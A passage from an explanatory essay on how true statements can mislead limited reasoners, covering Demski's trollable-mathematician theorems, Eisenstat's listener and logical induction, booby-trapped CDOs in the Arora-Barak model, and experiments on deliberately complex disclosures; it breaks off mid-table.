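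A natural compromise is to require beliefs to respect only the simplest part of logic, the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if". Such beliefs are called *propositionally coherent*. For instance, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to one, and two sentences have the same probability if a truth table shows they are equivalent. No truth table reveals a digit of π, so a claim about the digit can keep its probability of a half. When the listener hears a theorem, they rule out the cases in which it is false and rescale the rest by Bayes' rule. But a sender who announces only true theorems can push this listener's belief in an unsettled claim as close to zero or one as the sender likes.

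### Halving the odds

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski (2016) proved several versions of this result. The simplest, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, has a proof only a few lines long. It uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A *theorem* is a sentence that has a proof from the axioms, and a sentence is *refutable* if its negation is a theorem. The result assumes that the listener's beliefs are propositionally coherent, give no theorem a probability of zero, and are *computable*, meaning that a program can calculate the listener's probability for any sentence.

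Take a claim x that the listener is unsure about, and suppose the sender knows a theorem y for which P(y | x) is at most 1/2. The sender announces "x implies y". This is a theorem too, because y is. For the listener it rules out only the case where x is true and y is false, so the new odds on x are

P(x and y) / P(not x) = P(y | x) · P(x) / P(not x),

which is at most half the old odds.

Suppose the listener gives x and y a probability of 1/2 each and sees no connection between them. Out of 100 equally likely cases, x is true in 50, and y is also true in 25 of those. The announcement rules out the 25 cases where x is true and y is false. In the 75 cases left, x is true in 25, so its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The updated beliefs meet the same conditions as before, so the sender can find another suitable theorem and repeat the process. Ten such theorems lower the odds of x from even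 to at most 1 to 1,024, a probability below 0.1%.

Mathematicians sometimes reason in a similar way. The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). Demski suggests that learning this may lower someone's belief in the axiom.

To raise the listener's belief in x, the sender applies the same trick to "not x". It finds a theorem y for which P(y | not x) is at most 1/2 and announces "if x is false, then y", which at least doubles the odds on x. A sender who alternates the two tricks can make the listener's belief in some undecidable sentences swing between nearly zero and nearly one forever. If x has a proof or a refutation, the swings end when the listener learns of that proof or refutation, but until then the listener can be almost certain of the wrong answer.

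The sender must not reveal that y is true. In the example with 100 cases, a listener who also learns y is left with 25 cases where x is true and 25 where it is false, so their belief in x returns to 1/2. A proof of "x implies y" that began by proving y would therefore undo the shift in belief. The method works on a listener who updates on the announced sentence and ignores its proof.

### Why there is always a suitable theorem

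Suppose there were no suitable y, so that P(y | x) was above 1/2 for every theorem y. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so P(z | x) would be below 1/2 for every refutable sentence z. A program could then compute the listener's probability for any sentence, given x, and output "yes" if it was above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. It would output "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence.

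If the axioms are consistent, no program can answer every sentence, with "yes" for all theorems and "no" for all refutable sentences. Suppose a program S could. A standard technique lets a program refer to its own text, so we can write a program D that runs S on the sentence "D prints 0", then prints 1 if S answers "yes" and 0 if S answers "no". If S answers "yes", D prints 1, and tracing D's steps gives a proof that it does not print 0, so S has answered "yes" to a refutable sentence. If S answers "no", D prints 0, and tracing its steps proves the sentence, so S has answered "no" to a theorem.

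So at least one theorem has a probability of 1/2 or less, given x. A sender with a copy of the listener's beliefs can find one by going through the theorems and computing the listener's probability for each. The search always ends, but the proof doesn't limit how long it takes or how long y is.

Demski's main theorem covers a listener who updates on "y has a proof" instead of on y. The conditions on x change a little, but the sender can still push belief up and down.

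### Where the persuasion bound breaks

Suppose x is true and the listener initially gives it a probability of 1/2. Under the persuasion bound, the listener's probability for x should end up at 1/1,025 or less at most once in 1,024 times, but this sender can push it that low every time.

The arithmetic behind the bound still holds in the listener's own probabilities. In the example with 100 cases, the listener considered 25 in which "x implies y" is false, all with x true. Including those cases satisfies the averaging rule, since 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 1/2. But they were never possible, because y is a theorem.

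The argument wrongly assumes that the listener knows how often the sender sends each message when the claim is true and when it is false. The listener thinks that, if x is true, ten such announcements would all be true at most once in 1,024 times, but they always are. An ideal listener wouldn't make this mistake, because they would already know that each y is a theorem.

The same trick works on claims outside mathematics. Suppose the trillionth digit of π is even, and a car dealer truthfully says of a rival's car, "Either that car is unreliable or the trillionth digit of π is even." A coherent listener who gave a probability of 1/2 to the car being reliable and 1/2 to the digit being even should lower the car's probability of being reliable to 1/3. Nine more such statements, each about a different even digit, would bring it below 0.1%.

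This would persuade hardly anyone. Listeners would see that the digit has nothing to do with the car, and that the dealer would have said "odd" if the digit had been odd. The dealer would have said the same thing whether or not the car was reliable, so the right response is to ignore the remark.

The theorem is also a limited threat to everyday claims, because its proof needs an endless supply of theorems with no limit on their length. If only a finite number of yes-or-no facts matter, a long enough calculation settles every logical relation among them, and a listener who has done it can't be moved in this way. Listeners who can't complete the calculation may still be vulnerable, but how vulnerable depends on how much computation it takes, which the theorem doesn't quantify. The theorem also doesn't show that someone could talk a juror out of a correct verdict with ten true remarks, since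 people don't update on stray implications as mechanically as the theorem's listener does.

### A sender who only recites theorems

The defence against the car dealer was to ask why the sender said what it did. Someone suggested the same defence to Demski in a discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A listener who expects to hear a lot of evidence against x should hardly react when it comes.

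In a follow-up later in 2016, Demski sketched a proof that a listener can't do this just by predicting the sender. Prediction helps because a listener who already gives "x implies y" a probability of 99% changes its beliefs very little on hearing it. But one simple sender defeats every listener of this kind. It lists all the theorems y₁, y₂, y₃, ... in a fixed, mechanical order and announces "x implies y₁", "x implies y₂" and so on. It doesn't need a copy of the listener's beliefs or look for theorems that do particular damage.

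After n announcements, the odds on x are the original odds multiplied by P(y₁ and … and yₙ | x). This factor can only shrink as n grows. Suppose it levelled off at some positive number r. Given x and the first n theorems, the probability that all the other theorems are true would be r divided by the factor so far. This quotient approaches 1, so it would eventually pass 1/2. From then on the listener, given x, would think every theorem more than 50% likely and every refutable sentence less than 50% likely. A program that computed these beliefs could separate theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible. So the factor and the odds on x both fall to zero.

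The sender can keep lowering the listener's odds even if the listener has far more computing power and knows exactly what the sender will announce next. Predicting the announcements does make the odds fall more slowly. Suppose the listener's doubt about each new theorem, given x and the earlier theorems, shrinks from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. After n announcements the odds have been divided by n + 1, so it takes almost a million announcements to divide them by a million. To keep the odds from falling toward zero, the doubts would have to shrink faster than this, and no listener who meets the conditions can make them shrink fast enough.

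Listeners can protect themselves by proving the theorems before the sender mentions them, because the sender then has nothing new to tell them. This works only if they don't choose what to prove by guessing what the sender will say. Demski was more worried about mathematicians misleading themselves, since someone working alone might happen to prove theorems in an order that has the same effect as the sender's.

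### Beliefs about the next announcement

Demski (2018) describes a repair by Sam Eisenstat in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. Eisenstat's listener has a prior over the whole sequence of announcements. Each sentence s has a positive weight μ(s), and the weights sum to one. The listener imagines that the sender draws sentences at random with these weights and skips any that would contradict the earlier ones by truth-table logic. The probability of x is the chance that x appears anywhere in the sequence. When the sender announces a sentence, the listener updates on its appearing at that position.

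This keeps the listener's belief in x between fixed limits. As long as the announcements so far leave x open, the chance that x comes next is at least μ(x), so the probability of x can't fall below μ(x). Likewise, it can't rise above 1 − μ(not x). Hearing "x implies y" can still lower the probability of x, because a later announcement of "not y" would now refute x, but x might be announced before "not y", and the weight of x never shrinks. If x and "not x" each have a weight of 1%, the probability of x stays between 1% and 99% until the announcements prove or refute x.

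The listener assumes that the draws are random, but the limits hold even if a hostile sender chooses the order. Demski also shows that the listener's beliefs converge, and that their final values depend only on which sentences the sender eventually announces, not on the order.

One objection is that this listener learns no deep regularities. Suppose the sender confirms, one number at a time, that every number up to a million has some property. The listener still has no reason to expect the next number to have it, because no truth table connects the cases. The listener doesn't learn about the sender either. After a thousand announcements that all count against x, the listener still expects the next one to be chosen at random.

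Another objection is that the limits are loose for all but finitely many sentences. The weights add up to one, so no more than 100 sentences can have a weight of 1% or more. If the weight halves with each extra bit of sentence length, a 200-bit sentence has a lower limit of around 10⁻⁶⁰, which is no practical protection. The listener can protect a short list of important claims by giving them large weights, but has to choose the list in advance.

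Appel's *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) is an unfinished attempt to make this kind of listener learn patterns. Appel's listener also draws programs at random, each of which accepts or rejects possible next sentences, and relies on the ones that have accepted everything so far. Appel found that a useful program can end up rejecting both a sentence and its negation, so the listener comes to expect that the program will eventually stop applying. Appel also notes that full propositional consistency rules out uncertainty about hard logic puzzles, although real reasoners are uncertain about them. Solving such puzzles is NP-hard, so even Eisenstat's listener is not computationally bounded.

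### Four properties that no listener can combine

In 2020 Demski argued that any Bayesian listener who hears a series of claims has to give something up. No such listener can have all four of these properties:

- a *rich hypothesis space*, which means giving some probability to the sender listing any set of statements that a program could list
- trust in the sender's honesty, so that P(X | the sender claims X) = 1
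- *minimal consistency*, which means that P(X) + P(not X) is never more than 1
- computable beliefs.

Demski labels this a theorem or conjecture and only sketches a proof. Suppose the sender is listing the theorems of arithmetic. The listener gives this hypothesis some probability from the start, and because its predictions keep coming true, its probability eventually passes 50%. The listener now thinks it more than 50% likely that any given theorem will eventually appear on the list. Since they trust the list, they must already give every theorem a probability above 50%. By minimal consistency, they give every refutable sentence a probability below 50%. A program that computed these beliefs could therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

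This sender is honest and simple, and the listener may be able to predict its next remark perfectly. The trouble comes from the usual advice about filtered evidence, which is to update on the fact that the sender said something. To follow it fully, the listener needs expectations about everything the sender might ever say, and beliefs about the world that are consistent with those expectations.

Bayesians can reply that nobody expected to do the exact calculation. Exact updating is already intractable for large networks of ordinary facts, but Bayes' rule can still be the standard that a practical method tries to approximate. Bayesians can also give up the rich hypothesis space. No real speaker lists theorems forever, and the proof no longer works if the listener assumes the sender will stop within a billion words.

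The second reply seems right for everyday conversation. The first is weaker than it looks. Once the listener is 95% sure that the sender is listing the theorems, the listener's probability is at least 95% for every theorem and at most 5% for every refutable sentence. Estimates of these probabilities accurate to within 40 percentage points would be enough to tell theorems from refutable sentences, so no program can guarantee even that accuracy.

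Eisenstat's listener avoids the contradiction because it doesn't have a rich hypothesis space. The listener is certain that the sender will eventually settle every sentence, so it assigns zero probability to a sender who lists only the theorems of arithmetic.

### Beliefs as market prices

Another option is to stop requiring the listener to update by Bayes' rule. The classic argument for coherent probabilities is that a bookmaker can sell someone with incoherent beliefs a set of bets that is sure to lose. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, point out that this standard is too strict for limited reasoners, because a bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the customer doesn't can do the same, so only a logically omniscient customer is safe. The paper's criterion is instead that no bettor with limited computing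 power can win without limit from the reasoner.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues treat beliefs as prices. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and its price each day is the listener's current probability for that sentence. A separate process announces proved sentences over time. Traders buy and sell shares using strategies computable in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A *logical inductor* is a listener whose prices no such trader can exploit. The paper proves that for any order of theorems a program can generate, there is a computable logical inductor.

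A sender can't keep a logical inductor's belief swinging forever. If the price of x kept falling below 10 cents and rising above 90, a simple trader could buy at the low price, sell at the high one and make more than 80 cents each time. Its profits would grow without limit, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out. The inductor's beliefs must therefore converge, and in the limit they are fully coherent.

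A logical inductor also learns the regularities that Eisenstat's listener misses. If an efficient program generates a series of theorems, the inductor learns to give the nth theorem a probability near 1 by day n, even if the proof arrives much later. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. A logical inductor listening to the sender who recites "x implies y₁", "x implies y₂" and so on learns to believe the later theorems before the sender gets to them.

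The algorithm in the paper avoids Demski's conflict because its beliefs on any one day are incomplete. It has prices for only a finite number of sentences and gives every other sentence, including nearly all the theorems, probability zero. Its beliefs need not be consistent with what it expects to hear later.

All of these guarantees are asymptotic, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. It finds each day's prices by brute-force search, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". It considers the possible traders in a fixed order and gives later ones less influence. The inequalities in the proof imply that the trader in place k, with losses capped at b dollars, can win at most about 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For the hundredth trader with a two-dollar cap, that limit is about 10³¹ dollars. If that trader is the one that profits from the swings, the guarantee allows more than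 10³¹ swings between 10% and 90%.

No program can compute how long a logical inductor will take to become and stay 99% sure of a given theorem. A listener who used a logical inductor would therefore have no general way to tell whether the sender could still change their current belief.

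## Can a seller hide bad assets in fully published data?

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) showed that a bank selling pooled loans can publish the contents of every pool and still hide that it has concentrated its worst loans in some of them. Each published fact, such as which pool a loan is in, is true and unremarkable. Only the overall pattern is damaging, and buyers probably can't detect it. The bank therefore arouses less suspicion than a dealer who brings up the digits of π or a manufacturer who states a test result as a fact about a 617-digit number.

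### Why banks pool loans

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how a market can fail when only the sellers know which goods are bad. Arora and colleagues (2011) illustrate the problem with a used-car market. Suppose a working car is worth $1,000 and one car in five is a worthless lemon. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $800. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only lemons are left and nobody buys. Trade continues only if a good car is worth at least $200 more to the buyer than to its owner, a gap called the *lemon cost*.

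Banks have the same problem with loans, and pooling helps. Suppose a bank holds 100 mortgages that each pay $1 million or nothing, and borrowers default independently. The bank sells a claim to the first $80 million of income, called the senior tranche, and keeps the rest. These products are called *collateralized debt obligations*, or CDOs. If the default rate is 15% rather than 10%, expected income falls by $5 million for the whole pool but by only about $150,000 for the senior tranche, because its owner loses nothing until more than 20 borrowers default. A buyer who is unsure of the default rate can therefore still price the tranche fairly accurately.

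The economist Peter DeMarzo proved in 2005 that a single CDO of this type brings the lemon cost close to zero as the number of loans grows. Arora and colleagues asked what happens when a bank has too many loans for one CDO and has to sell thousands of CDOs.

### How the seller builds a booby trap

In the model, the bank's loans fall into N classes, such as loans from one region to borrowers with similar credit scores. Each loan in a good class defaults with probability 1/2, while every loan in a lemon class defaults. The number of lemon classes is equally likely to be anything from zero to 2n, so the buyer expects n on average. Only the bank knows which classes are lemons. It sorts the loans into M pools of D loans each, with every loan in a pool from a different class, and publishes the contents of all the pools. It then sells a *binary CDO* on each pool, which pays a fixed sum, or nothing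 if too many of the pool's loans default.

Suppose there are 40,000 classes and 10,000 pools of 10,000 loans each, so each class has 2,500 loans. Let n be 200, so at most 400 classes, or 1%, are lemons. Suppose also that a CDO fails if more than 5,300 of its 10,000 loans default. Without lemons, a pool has 5,000 defaults on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so the chance of failure is one in a billion. If 400 classes are lemons and the bank fills the pools at random, each pool gets about 100 lemon loans. The average rises to 5,050 defaults, but the chance of failure is still less than one in three million.

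Now suppose the bank puts 900 lemon loans into one pool, making up 9% of it. The other 9,100 loans produce 4,550 defaults on average, for a total of 5,450 with the lemons. The CDO would almost never fail without the lemons, but with them it fails about 99.9% of the time.

This works because chance variation in a large pool is small relative to its size. The number of defaults has a standard deviation of √D/2, so a moderate multiple of √D extra lemons is enough to push a pool over its limit. If the pool is four times as large, the seller needs only twice as many extra lemons. Arora and colleagues call the overloaded pools a *booby trap*. The remaining pools get slightly fewer lemons than they would have by chance.

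### How a buyer could find it

The published data form a graph, which is a diagram with a dot for every class and every pool, and a line joining a pool to a class if the pool contains a loan from that class. A booby trap is a *planted dense subgraph*, meaning a set of pools and a set of classes with more lines between them than chance would produce.

A buyer with unlimited computing power can rule out a trap without knowing which classes are lemons. The buyer checks each of the about 10⁹⁷¹ possible sets of 400 classes to see whether that set is over-represented in some group of pools. If no set is, the portfolio is safe. If one is, the portfolio is suspect, because random pooling almost never creates such a pattern.

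The buyer might find a cleverer method. The *densest subgraph assumption* is that no efficient method can tell a random graph from one with a planted dense subgraph, as long as the planted subgraph is large enough and not too dense. If m is the number of trapped pools and d is the number of extra lemons in each, the main condition is that (md²/n)² is much smaller than MD²/N. When d is about √D, this lets the seller trap up to roughly n√(M/N) pools.

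### Is the problem still hard in late 2026?

The densest subgraph assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a 2009 post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), described the buyer's task as NP-complete. Barak explained in the comments that the paper needs average-case hardness, since the buyer faces random-looking graphs rather than worst-case ones.

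AI systems have recently refuted some well-known assumptions about hardness. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the *exponential time hypothesis*, on which researchers had based hundreds of results. It held that solving a standard type of logic puzzle with n variables takes time exponential in n. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic are only slightly faster, reducing the exponent from n to about n log log n/√(log n). Brunner and colleagues show that many of these results survive, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990.

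One surviving result concerns the worst-case version of the buyer's problem, which is to find the k points in a graph with the most lines between them. Manurangsi revised *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (2016) the day after OpenAI announced the refutation. Under a hypothesis that Brunner and colleagues prove equivalent to the 1990 one, no efficient method can guarantee an answer within any constant factor of the best. Nobody has derived even constant-factor hardness from P ≠ NP alone. The best known algorithm, from 2010, guarantees only a factor of about n^(1/4) on a graph with n points.

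The average-case evidence comes mainly from the *planted clique* problem, in which someone hides k points that are all joined to one another in a random graph. In a graph with a million points, exhaustive search could detect a clique of little more than 40. The known efficient methods need k to be around √n, or hundreds of points here. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) presents methods that work for smaller multiples of √n, but k must still grow in proportion to √n. It also lists several broad families of algorithms that provably fail below that scale. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) cites proofs that finding planted dense subgraphs is at least as hard as planted clique, but only for certain sizes and densities. Even a proof of the planted clique conjecture might therefore leave the booby-trap version open.

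Nobody seems to have refuted either assumption as of November 2026, but AI systems are producing results so fast that this could soon change. That month, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted another hardness hypothesis with a result that came almost entirely from AI. That hypothesis concerned the exact exponent in a running time, so a modest speed-up was enough to disprove it.

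A modest improvement in algorithms could also disprove the densest subgraph assumption, because Arora and colleagues stated it in nearly the strongest form that the algorithms of the time allowed. They point out that this would only lower their estimates of the harm, since the seller would have to set a smaller trap. An efficient method for finding even small traps would remove the problem, but it would be a much bigger breakthrough.

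### What the trap costs

Arora and colleagues measure the lemon cost as the expected payout with no lemons, minus the lowest expected payout the seller can arrange with 2n lemon classes. One unit is what a class would pay if every loan in it were repaid, and a good class is worth half a unit on average. Without pooling, 2n lemon classes cost n units.

With binary CDOs, the cost is the number of failed pools times the value of each pool, and that value is roughly N/M, ignoring constant factors. In an honestly random portfolio, even the worst choice of lemon classes can overload only about n/√D pools, so the cost is about nN/(M√D). With a booby trap, about n√(M/N) pools fail, and the cost is about n√(N/M).

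| Product | Honest pooling | Booby trap |
|---|---|---|
| Loans sold without pooling | n | n |
| Binary CDOs | n · N/(M√D) = 0.04n | n · √(N/M) = 2n |
| Tranched CDOs | n · N/(MD) = 0.0004n | n · √(N/(MD)) = 0.02n |

The numbers are for the example above, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Honest binary CDOs nearly eliminate the lemon cost, but booby-trapped ones double it. Tranched CDOs, like the senior tranche in the mortgage example, lose only the amount by which defaults exceed the limit. Even when booby-trapped, they leave the buyer much better off than unpooled loans would. Arora and colleagues defend the binary model by arguing that in practice even a small loss can trigger a rating downgrade or a lawsuit, so the damage is rarely gradual. They also found that CDOs built from other CDOs are more vulnerable. In the binary version of these, with suitable sizes, a trap can wipe out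 almost the whole payout.

The constants matter a great deal here. Arora and colleagues say that theirs are reasonable and that most of the effects are already significant with numbers in the thousands. But the trap above needed 900 extra lemons per pool, or 9√D, and the number of pools the seller can safely trap shrinks with the square of that multiple, from 100 to 100/81, or one or two. The assumption no longer guarantees that the buyer will miss a larger trap in this market. The figure of 2n therefore shows how the cost grows in extremely large markets, but it greatly overstates what a seller could take from this one.

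### A buyer who expects the trap

A buyer who assumes that the bank filled the pools at random will overpay for a booby-trapped portfolio. Buyers who know about the danger can't tell which portfolios contain traps, but they can estimate how often sellers plant them and offer less accordingly, so on average they don't overpay. Their beliefs still obey the averaging rule. According to *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary published with the shorter article, sellers either profit by fooling buyers or face buyers who have learned to distrust them.

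When the buyer is wary, the harm is lost trade. An honest bank wants to prove that its portfolio has no trap, but there is no known short proof that a graph lacks a dense subgraph. So unraveling fails even though the bank has disclosed everything about its pools. The buyer has to treat honest and dishonest sellers alike, and honest sellers find the price too low to accept.

Arora and colleagues estimate the loss with a version of DeMarzo's model. The seller needs cash and values a dollar of future loan income at only 90 cents. It can signal that its loans are good by keeping a share of what it offers. The table covers a seller with an average number of lemons, when up to a fifth of the classes might be lemons. Losses are percentages of the whole portfolio's value without lemons.

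| Arrangement | Seller's loss | Share of the product sold |
|---|---|---|
| One CDO for all the loans | 1.0% | 100% |
| Many CDOs, buyer with unlimited computing power | 2.3% | 88% |
| Loans sold without pooling | 6.2% | 31% |
| Many CDOs, computationally bounded buyer | 8.5% | 6% |
| No sale | 9.0% | 0% |

The losses are Arora and colleagues' figures, and the shares follow from the same formula. When the buyer can't check for traps, the seller is only slightly better off selling than not selling. The exact numbers depend on how far the buyer thinks a trap could reduce the payout, an amount Arora and colleagues assumed for the illustration.

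### After the loans default

Detection gets easier once the buyer knows which loans defaulted. In the basic model, all 2,500 loans in a lemon class default, which would practically never happen in a good class. The buyer can therefore identify the lemon classes and count how many of their loans were in each failed pool.

The seller can avoid this if the lemons are less extreme. For example, default rates might range from 20% to 80% in good classes and from 50% to 80% in lemon classes. Lemons are worse on average, at 65% against 50%, but half of the good classes have rates that a lemon class could also have. For a slightly different type of random portfolio, Arora and colleagues proved that if a trap of this kind is hard to locate before the sale, it stays hard to locate afterwards. The buyer might be able to show that something is wrong with the portfolio as a whole, but not which pools the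 seller rigged. This version requires CDOs with a thinner safety margin, so lemons do more damage even under honest pooling.

A contract could require the seller to pay a fine if anyone later found a suspicious pattern. But a bank that has to satisfy many other constraints when it fills its pools might create such a pattern by accident. A buyer who noticed it could say nothing, wait to see how the loans performed, and claim the fine only if they did badly.

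### Products that are harder to rig

One solution is to change the rule that decides when a CDO pays. A rule that counts defaults is easy to manipulate because √D lemons can change the result. Arora and colleagues suggest using functions that a seller can't shift without controlling the outcomes of many more loans. The seller would then have to plant a much denser pattern, which known algorithms may be able to find.

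A product could, for example, pay only if an odd number of loans were repaid. The seller would then have to control nearly all the loans in a pool to change the odds of payment much, but few investors would want a product that can become worthless because one more borrower repaid. A more sensible rule groups the loans in threes, takes the majority result in each group, and repeats the process on those results until one is left. In a pool of 6,561 loans, this raises the number the seller would need to control from about 81, the square root of the pool size, to about 256.

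*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman 2010) keeps ordinary CDOs but takes away the seller's choice of graph. Checking an arbitrary graph for dense subgraphs seems hard, but mathematicians know how to construct graphs that provably have none. A regulator could require every seller to use one of these, or a seller could adopt one to attract buyers. The seller still decides which asset goes at which point, but no placement helps much. Buyers only have to check that the seller used the prescribed graph, which is easy.

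The graphs are *expanders*, which means that any small set of assets is spread over nearly as many pools as possible. Few pools can then contain more than one lemon, wherever the seller puts the lemons. Zuckerman proved that this limits what a dishonest seller can gain from any tranche, even when the defaults depend on a common factor such as the state of the economy.

The proof requires the number of lemons, multiplied by the number of pools each appears in, to be smaller than the total number of pools. The worked example is far from meeting this condition, because the loans from its 400 lemon classes fill a million places in 10,000 pools. Zuckerman leaves such dense portfolios as an open problem.

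### Did sellers actually do this?

Nobody has shown that sellers actually hid bad assets this way. The closest case in the shorter article is Abacus, a CDO from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. In 2010 the US financial regulator alleged that the bank had let an investor who was betting against the product help choose its mortgages. The buyers, who didn't know this, lost almost $1 billion. But the allegation was about how the bank selected bad assets for a single product, not about a pattern hidden across thousands of published pools. Zuckerman, citing Michael Lewis's book *The Big Short*, remarks that sellers do appear to have packed lemons into CDOs before the 2008 crisis, but that isn't evidence that they hid them in a pattern too hard for buyers to detect computationally.

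Evidence would be hard to get even if such traps were common. Buyers couldn't see all of a bank's products, and the theory predicts that a well-made trap is difficult to find. It is also unclear how well the model fits the market. Zuckerman notes that an individual mortgage doesn't usually belong to several CDOs, so the model applies to mortgages only if similar loans count as one class. But contracts that insure against a company's default often underlie several products. In the comments on CITP's post, Barak agreed that the paper had not studied real products, but argued that real-world complexity should make the buyer's task harder.

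Barak also said that in practice people evaluated CDOs by running simple random simulations, which miss planted dense subgraphs, and didn't try the best available algorithms. A seller could therefore have hidden bad assets from these buyers with an arrangement that was too complicated for them to examine, even if some efficient method could have detected it.

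## Do people see through true reports that are made hard to read?

A listener who can't work out what a report means can still notice that it is hard to read. If senders complicate only bad news, the listener can infer from the difficulty alone that the news is bad. Unraveling then works as it does with silence, because the listener can treat a complex report like a withheld one.

The earlier claim has a prior of 0.5 and ten clues, each favourable with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Here the sender must report all ten. The sender states the five favourable clues in plain words and puts each of the five unfavourable ones in a page of dense footnotes. A listener who counts only the plain clues multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times and arrives at a probability of 0.88. A listener who assumes that every dense page holds an unfavourable clue also divides the odds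 by 1.5 five times and gets the correct answer, 0.5, without reading the footnotes.

The inference is much weaker if good news is sometimes complicated for honest reasons. Suppose half of all favourable clues can't be put plainly. A clue then takes up a dense page with probability 0.7 if the claim is true (0.4 for the unfavourable clues plus half of 0.6) and 0.8 if it is false. Each dense page now divides the odds by only 1.14, and five of them lower the listener's probability that the claim is true from 0.88 to 0.80. That is the right posterior for someone who can't decode the pages. Such listeners are still right on average, but a sender with five bad clues has hidden most of their effect.

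### When the best news is complicated too

Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, model this problem with a company manager who must report her news to investors. She can write simply, give technical detail from which experts learn more and other investors learn nothing, or pad the report with irrelevant technicalities. All investors can see whether a report is complex, but only experts can tell useful detail from padding. In equilibrium, the manager gives technical detail when her news is very good, writes simply when it is middling, and pads when it is very bad.

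In one version of the equilibrium, managers with moderately bad news issue simple reports, and share prices react better on average to complex reports than to simple ones, so an investor who had learned to treat complexity as a bad sign would be wrong. Another version, in which complex reports lower the price on average, exists only if the average investor learns nearly as much from a simple report as from a detailed one.

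The model avoids unraveling only by assuming that some managers have no choice about how they write, so an investor can never be sure that a complex report was deliberate. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) describes a model by Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen that relies on a similar doubt. In that model, chance sometimes overrides the sender's choice, which can completely prevent unraveling even when the listener reasons perfectly.

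Aghamolla and Smith also sorted American companies' quarterly reports from 1994 to 2019 by how the share price moved when the company announced its earnings. The reports that went with the largest rises and falls were the hardest to read. The pattern is real but very faint. The group averages on the Fog index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs, all lie between roughly 19.5 and 19.7, a difference too small for any investor to notice in a single report.

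### An experiment in which complexity had no honest use

In the field, it is hard to know whether a sender's report had to be complicated, so Jin and colleagues designed a laboratory game in which a simple report was always possible. They recruited 294 people, all 25 or younger, at Harvard Business School. In each of 30 rounds, a computer paired the participants and made one person in each pair the sender. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and chose how many numbers the report would contain, from 1 to 20. The computer then picked that many whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. For example, a secret 3 could appear as 3 alone, as 7, −9, 4 and 1, or as a table of 20 numbers.

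The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. The sender couldn't lie, since every report contained the answer. After each round, both players learned the secret number, the length of the report and the guess.

If receivers had been sceptical enough, only senders with a 1 would have had reason to write a long report. But senders used more than five numbers 57% of the time, and 15 or more numbers 38% of the time.

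| Secret number | Reports with 15 or more numbers | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 62% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 39% | 5.2 |
| 8 | 14% | 7.7 |
| 10 | 9% | 9.6 |

The median guess was correct for every secret number, so most receivers must have done the sums. The others made mistakes that helped the senders. For reports with 20 numbers, the secret number averaged 3.5 and receivers' guesses averaged 4.1. Part of this gap arose because receivers ran out of time on about 10% of these reports, and the computer then entered a random guess, which was usually too high. Without those cases, the gap shrinks from 0.66 to 0.48.

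By the averaging rule, if receivers had reasoned perfectly and guessed what they expected the number to be, their guesses would have averaged 5.5, the same as the secret numbers, whatever the senders did. Their guesses actually averaged 5.7, so truthful senders pushed beliefs slightly higher overall than the rule allows. Nearly all of the effect came from the longest reports. Even so, measured from the lowest possible payoff, senders who drew a 2 earned about 71% more than they would have if receivers had seen through every report.

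Receivers did better by trying to add up the numbers than they would have by ignoring them. They missed by 1.1 on average, while someone who guessed 3 for every report with 15 or more numbers would have missed by about 1.9, given how often senders wrote such reports for each total.

### Why did receivers guess too high?

Jin and colleagues tested one possible explanation, naivety, which means not realising that long reports were bad news. After the last round, they asked everyone for the average secret number behind reports with 16 to 20 numbers. The average answer was 2.5. The true figure was 3.6, and receivers who faced such reports had guessed 4.2 on average. As a group, people believed that long reports were worse news than they really were, but guessed as if the news were better. Only 12.6% overestimated the average and so counted as naive.

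The other possibility is that receivers trusted their own arithmetic too much. Of the 160 people who also took a test with four sums of 20 numbers each, 33.8% overestimated how many they got right.

This makes guesses too high because the numbers behind long reports are mostly low, so a high total is often a mistake, even though people who add badly are about as likely to land below the right answer as above it. Suppose a receiver adds up a long report and gets 7. Based on the senders' choices, only about 5% of long reports concealed a 7. Jin and colleagues estimated that people got such sums right about 72.5% of the time. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine numbers, a receiver who gets 7 should be only 56% sure of it, and should expect the secret number to be about 5.5. A receiver who believes that they add correctly 95% of the time will be 90% sure, and will expect about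 6.7. Both receivers know exactly how senders behave, but the second gives that knowledge too little weight because they overestimate how often they add correctly.

To compare the explanations, Jin and colleagues simulated receivers who make arithmetic mistakes at the rate seen in the test, and measured how far the simulated guesses for long reports were from the truth.

| | Secret number 1–3 | 4–6 | 7–10 |
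|---|---|---|---|
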